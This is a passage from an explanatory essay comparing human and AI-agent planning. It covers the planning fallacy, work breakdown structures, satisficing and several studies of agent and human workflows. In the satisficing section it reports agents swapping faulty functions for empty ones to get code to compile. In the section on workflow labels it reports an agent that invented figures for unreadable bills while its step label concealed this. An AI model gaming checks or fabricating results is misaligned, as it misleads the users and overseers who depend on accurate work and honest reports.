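Students who thought aloud while predicting when they would finish a project mostly described how the work would go and rarely mentioned their past projects. Their predictions were no longer optimistic when the researchers had them recall past projects and relate those to the current one. People predicting someone else's completion time weren't optimistic either.

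Justin Kruger and Matt Evans tested another remedy in *If You Don't Want to Be Late, Enumerate* (2004). Some participants "unpacked" a task by listing its parts before estimating how long it would take. The tasks included holiday shopping, preparing for a date, formatting a document and preparing food. Unpacking led to longer estimates in all five experiments and more accurate ones in the last three. It had a larger effect on tasks with more parts.

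Models also tend to underestimate how much of their budget they will need, but not necessarily for the same reason. The students had relevant memories and didn't use them, whereas a model has no record of its earlier runs unless the harness supplies one. Developers could try both remedies by having the harness show the model how much of the budget similar tasks used and ask it to estimate each part separately.

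### Adding detail and adding work

Project managers often divide a job using a work breakdown structure, a tree that the US Department of Defense and NASA helped to standardise in the 1960s. The tree is usually organised by what the project must deliver, and the parts under each heading should add up to everything that heading covers. The lowest items, called work packages, are small enough for someone to estimate and take responsibility for. For the migration, it might look like this:

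```
Migrated application
    Data
        New tables
        Copied records
        Matching row counts
    Code
        Account queries
        Order queries
        Search queries
    Reports (to be detailed later)
    Switch-over (to be detailed later)
```

Project managers call the approach in the last two items rolling-wave planning. They plan near work in detail and far work in outline, then add detail as the work gets closer and they know more. ReCAP similarly splits only the first item on its list, while an agent with a fixed plan has to guess the details of the last step before taking the first.

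Looking ahead is also demanding for people. In an experiment on choosing routes across a branching display, *Prospective Optimization with Limited Resources* found a trade-off between how far ahead people looked and how often they reconsidered. Each further step doubles the number of possible paths, so someone with a fixed capacity for calculation can look further ahead only by reconsidering less often.

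Project managers also distinguish between adding detail and adding scope. Splitting "Switch-over" into five tasks makes the list longer, but the project stays the same size. Replacing an outdated library is new scope, and in a formally managed project someone has to approve it. An agent's plan tool usually records both as new tasks. The new-task rate *m* would therefore rise even if an agent only described its work in more detail, so estimates of *m* from logs should count the two kinds separately.

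A work breakdown structure is a professional convention, not a finding about how people naturally plan. Its main advantage here is that a heading such as "Reports" prompts someone to ask which reports exist. With a list of only actions, such as copying data and converting queries, it is easier to miss the nightly report script.

### Stopping at good enough

Simon argued in the 1950s that people usually can't find the best option because they don't know all the options and can't work out all the consequences. Instead, they set a standard and take the first option that meets it, which Simon called satisficing. Someone selling a house, for example, might decide on an acceptable price and take the first offer that reaches it. If no such offer comes, they lower the price, and if good offers come easily, they raise it.

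With enough information, the seller could calculate the best standard. Suppose that offers are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that waiting for another offer costs $c$. With a standard of $a$, another offer improves on it by $(1-a)^2/2$ on average. Waiting stops being worthwhile when this equals $c$, so the best standard is

$$a = 1 - \sqrt{2c}.$$

At $c$ = 0.02, the seller should accept any offer above 0.8, and will need five offers on average to get one. Simon argued that people rarely have this information, so they use a rough standard and adjust it.

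An agent that works until all the tests pass is satisficing, with the tests as its standard. Shrivastava's semantic early stopping instead ends the work when the drafts stop changing, whether or not they are good. A satisficing writer could keep the first acceptable draft, but it would need to judge each draft reliably and with little compute.

Lowering the standard makes sense for the seller but can be dangerous for an agent. During the Bun rewrite, agents replaced faulty functions with empty ones, which satisfied a request for code that compiled. In the migration, an agent could reasonably give up on tidying duplicated code, but it shouldn't decide that copying 95% of the orders is enough. A fixed contract, as in Liu's evidence-carrying termination, could prevent an agent from lowering requirements like this.

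### Task networks written by people and by a model

Hsiao and colleagues directly compared human and model decomposition by giving agents task networks, written rules for splitting a task. The harness gave the agent one task at a time, and a second model call had to confirm each task was complete before the agent could start the next. The agent could take up to 100 actions.

Human-written networks helped considerably. On 43 travel requests, GPT-oss-120b never chose a correct outbound flight without a network. With one, it chose the outbound flight correctly 81.4% of the time, both flights 60.5% of the time, and both flights and the hotel 39.5% of the time. In a block-stacking puzzle, it still succeeded 70% of the time as the problems grew, compared with less than 5% without a network.

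The researchers then had Gemini 2.5 Pro write networks for the block puzzle and for a game about moving groups of soldiers around a map. The agents did better with these networks than with none, but the results were mixed compared with the human-written networks. Hsiao and colleagues say that the model's networks were generally less specific than the human ones.

The human network for the soldiers game divides the units into three groups and then has a separate task for moving each group. Gemini's network has tasks for reading the request, planning a strategy and writing down the actions, which leaves the difficult part undivided. In the block puzzle, the human network has the agent unstack every block first. Gemini's has it clear only the misplaced blocks, which may take fewer moves but requires working out which ones are misplaced.

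The study compared only one human-written network with one model-written network in each of two games, so it can't show that people generally write better networks. Some of the gain over having no network also had little to do with splitting the goal well. Without a network, GPT-oss-120b tended to alternate between rereading the same two files until it ran out of actions, because the harness showed only the latest output and the model didn't take notes. The human-written and model-written networks both included tasks for taking notes.

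### The same jobs done by people and agents

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, compared people and agents on 16 office tasks involving data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. They hired three qualified freelancers for each task, 48 in all, and ran four agents on every task: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and OpenHands with two different models.

They recorded each worker's actions and screenshots, then extracted a workflow in four steps:

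1. Software split the recording wherever the screen changed sharply, such as when the worker switched from a browser to a code editor.
2. A language model merged neighbouring pieces that served the same purpose.
3. The model labelled the pieces and combined them into larger steps, working from the bottom up.
4. To compare two workflows, the model matched their steps, and people corrected the matches.

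People and agents shared 83.0% of their steps, almost always in the same order. People working without AI were about as similar to each other (84.0%). The detailed steps within these overlapped much less, with agents matching 34.9% of the steps taken by people who used programming tools and only 7.1% of the steps taken by people who didn't. Agents wrote code for nearly everything, even logo design, while people often used programs such as Excel and PowerPoint.

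Agents took 88.3% less time than people on tasks that both completed successfully. The freelancers charged $24.79 per task on average, while the two OpenHands agents cost $0.94 and $2.39. But the agents' success rates were 32.5–49.5% lower than the people's. If an agent costing $2.39 failed half the time and a freelancer redid those tasks, the average cost would be about $14.79 before counting the cost of finding the failures, which would reduce the saving from 90% to 40%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer agents would probably fail less often.

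People did more than the instructions required. Two of the three freelancers who designed a company web page made it work on phones and tablets as well as laptops, while every agent made only a laptop version. A client would probably welcome the extra work. People also reread the instructions during long tasks, which agents seldom did.

### Similar steps, different processes

The high overlap in steps doesn't show that agents plan as people do. The instructions for one task were to clean, analyse and visualise some data and then make slides, so anyone following them would produce roughly the same list. Models have also learned from human writing that includes project plans, recipes and manuals, so an agent can write a similar list without weighing the options as a person would.

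A step's label can also hide what the agent did. One agent couldn't read some scanned bills, so it made up plausible figures and put them in a spreadsheet. The extracted workflow still described the step as writing a script to extract the data. Wang and colleagues found that such labels often just repeated the user's instruction. Anyone comparing only the labels would have counted this step as similar to a person's.

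Human workflows could still be useful to agents. When researchers gave an agent a person's workflow for a task involving bills, it went through the bills one at a time and completed the task correctly. A human workflow didn't help on another task, where the agent couldn't navigate the file system. These are single examples, but they suggest that a human workflow helps only if the agent can carry out the steps.

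A better test of the planning process would change a task's conditions and check whether people and agents respond in the same way. For example, researchers could make planning require more effort in a navigation game like Correa's. If people then chose different subgoals and the agent kept the same ones, the two would be planning differently, even if they had originally chosen similar subgoals.

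### Planning together

People and agents can work through a plan together. In one of the office tasks, a person found the files that an agent couldn't reach, and the agent then did the analysis. Together they finished 68.7% faster than the person working alone. Among the freelancers, those who used AI for particular steps worked 24.3% faster than those who didn't use it, while those who relied on AI for the whole task worked 17.7% slower, partly because they had to check and correct the results. AI may not account for all of the difference, because the freelancers chose how to use it, and Wang and colleagues note that those who handed over the whole task may have been less expert.

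He, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, studied how people repair a model's plan. They showed 13 people at an industry research lab plans drawn as dependency graphs, some with errors, and had them correct the plans and answer questions. Each person did four tasks with a basic system that let them edit the graph by hand or ask the model to revise the whole plan. They did four more with a system that also let them request changes to selected tasks in the plan, and merge or split those tasks with the model's help.

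| Average | Basic system | System with extra tools |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks answered correctly | 71.2% | 63.5% |
| Plan completeness (out of 3) | 2.90 | 2.81 |
| Minutes per task | 8.2 | 8.3 |
| Mental effort of editing the graph (out of 7) | 4.4 | 3.9 |

The extra tools made editing feel easier but didn't improve the results. The difference in correct answers is only four tasks out of 52, so it could easily be due to chance. Neither condition had a person or a model working alone, so the study can't show whether planning together is better than planning alone.

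Ten of the 13 participants preferred to inspect the plan before running it, while the other three ran it early and used the errors as a guide. As participants got tired, they checked less and accepted results that merely looked plausible. This is a problem for any harness that relies on a user to approve a long plan, because the user may approve the later parts without reading them properly.

The researchers also tested how well the model repaired 1,150 plans that they had deliberately damaged. When a plan for an arithmetic problem was missing a step, the repaired plan gave the right answer 86.0% of the time if the model revised the whole plan, but only 12.8% if it saw and revised just the selected part. Letting it see the whole plan while revising only that part raised this to 37.8%. Revising only part of a plan did keep the rest unchanged, which matters if someone has already approved the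 rest. In the migration example, a user who notices that the report script is missing could let the model revise the whole plan, then check the differences to make sure the backup is still there.
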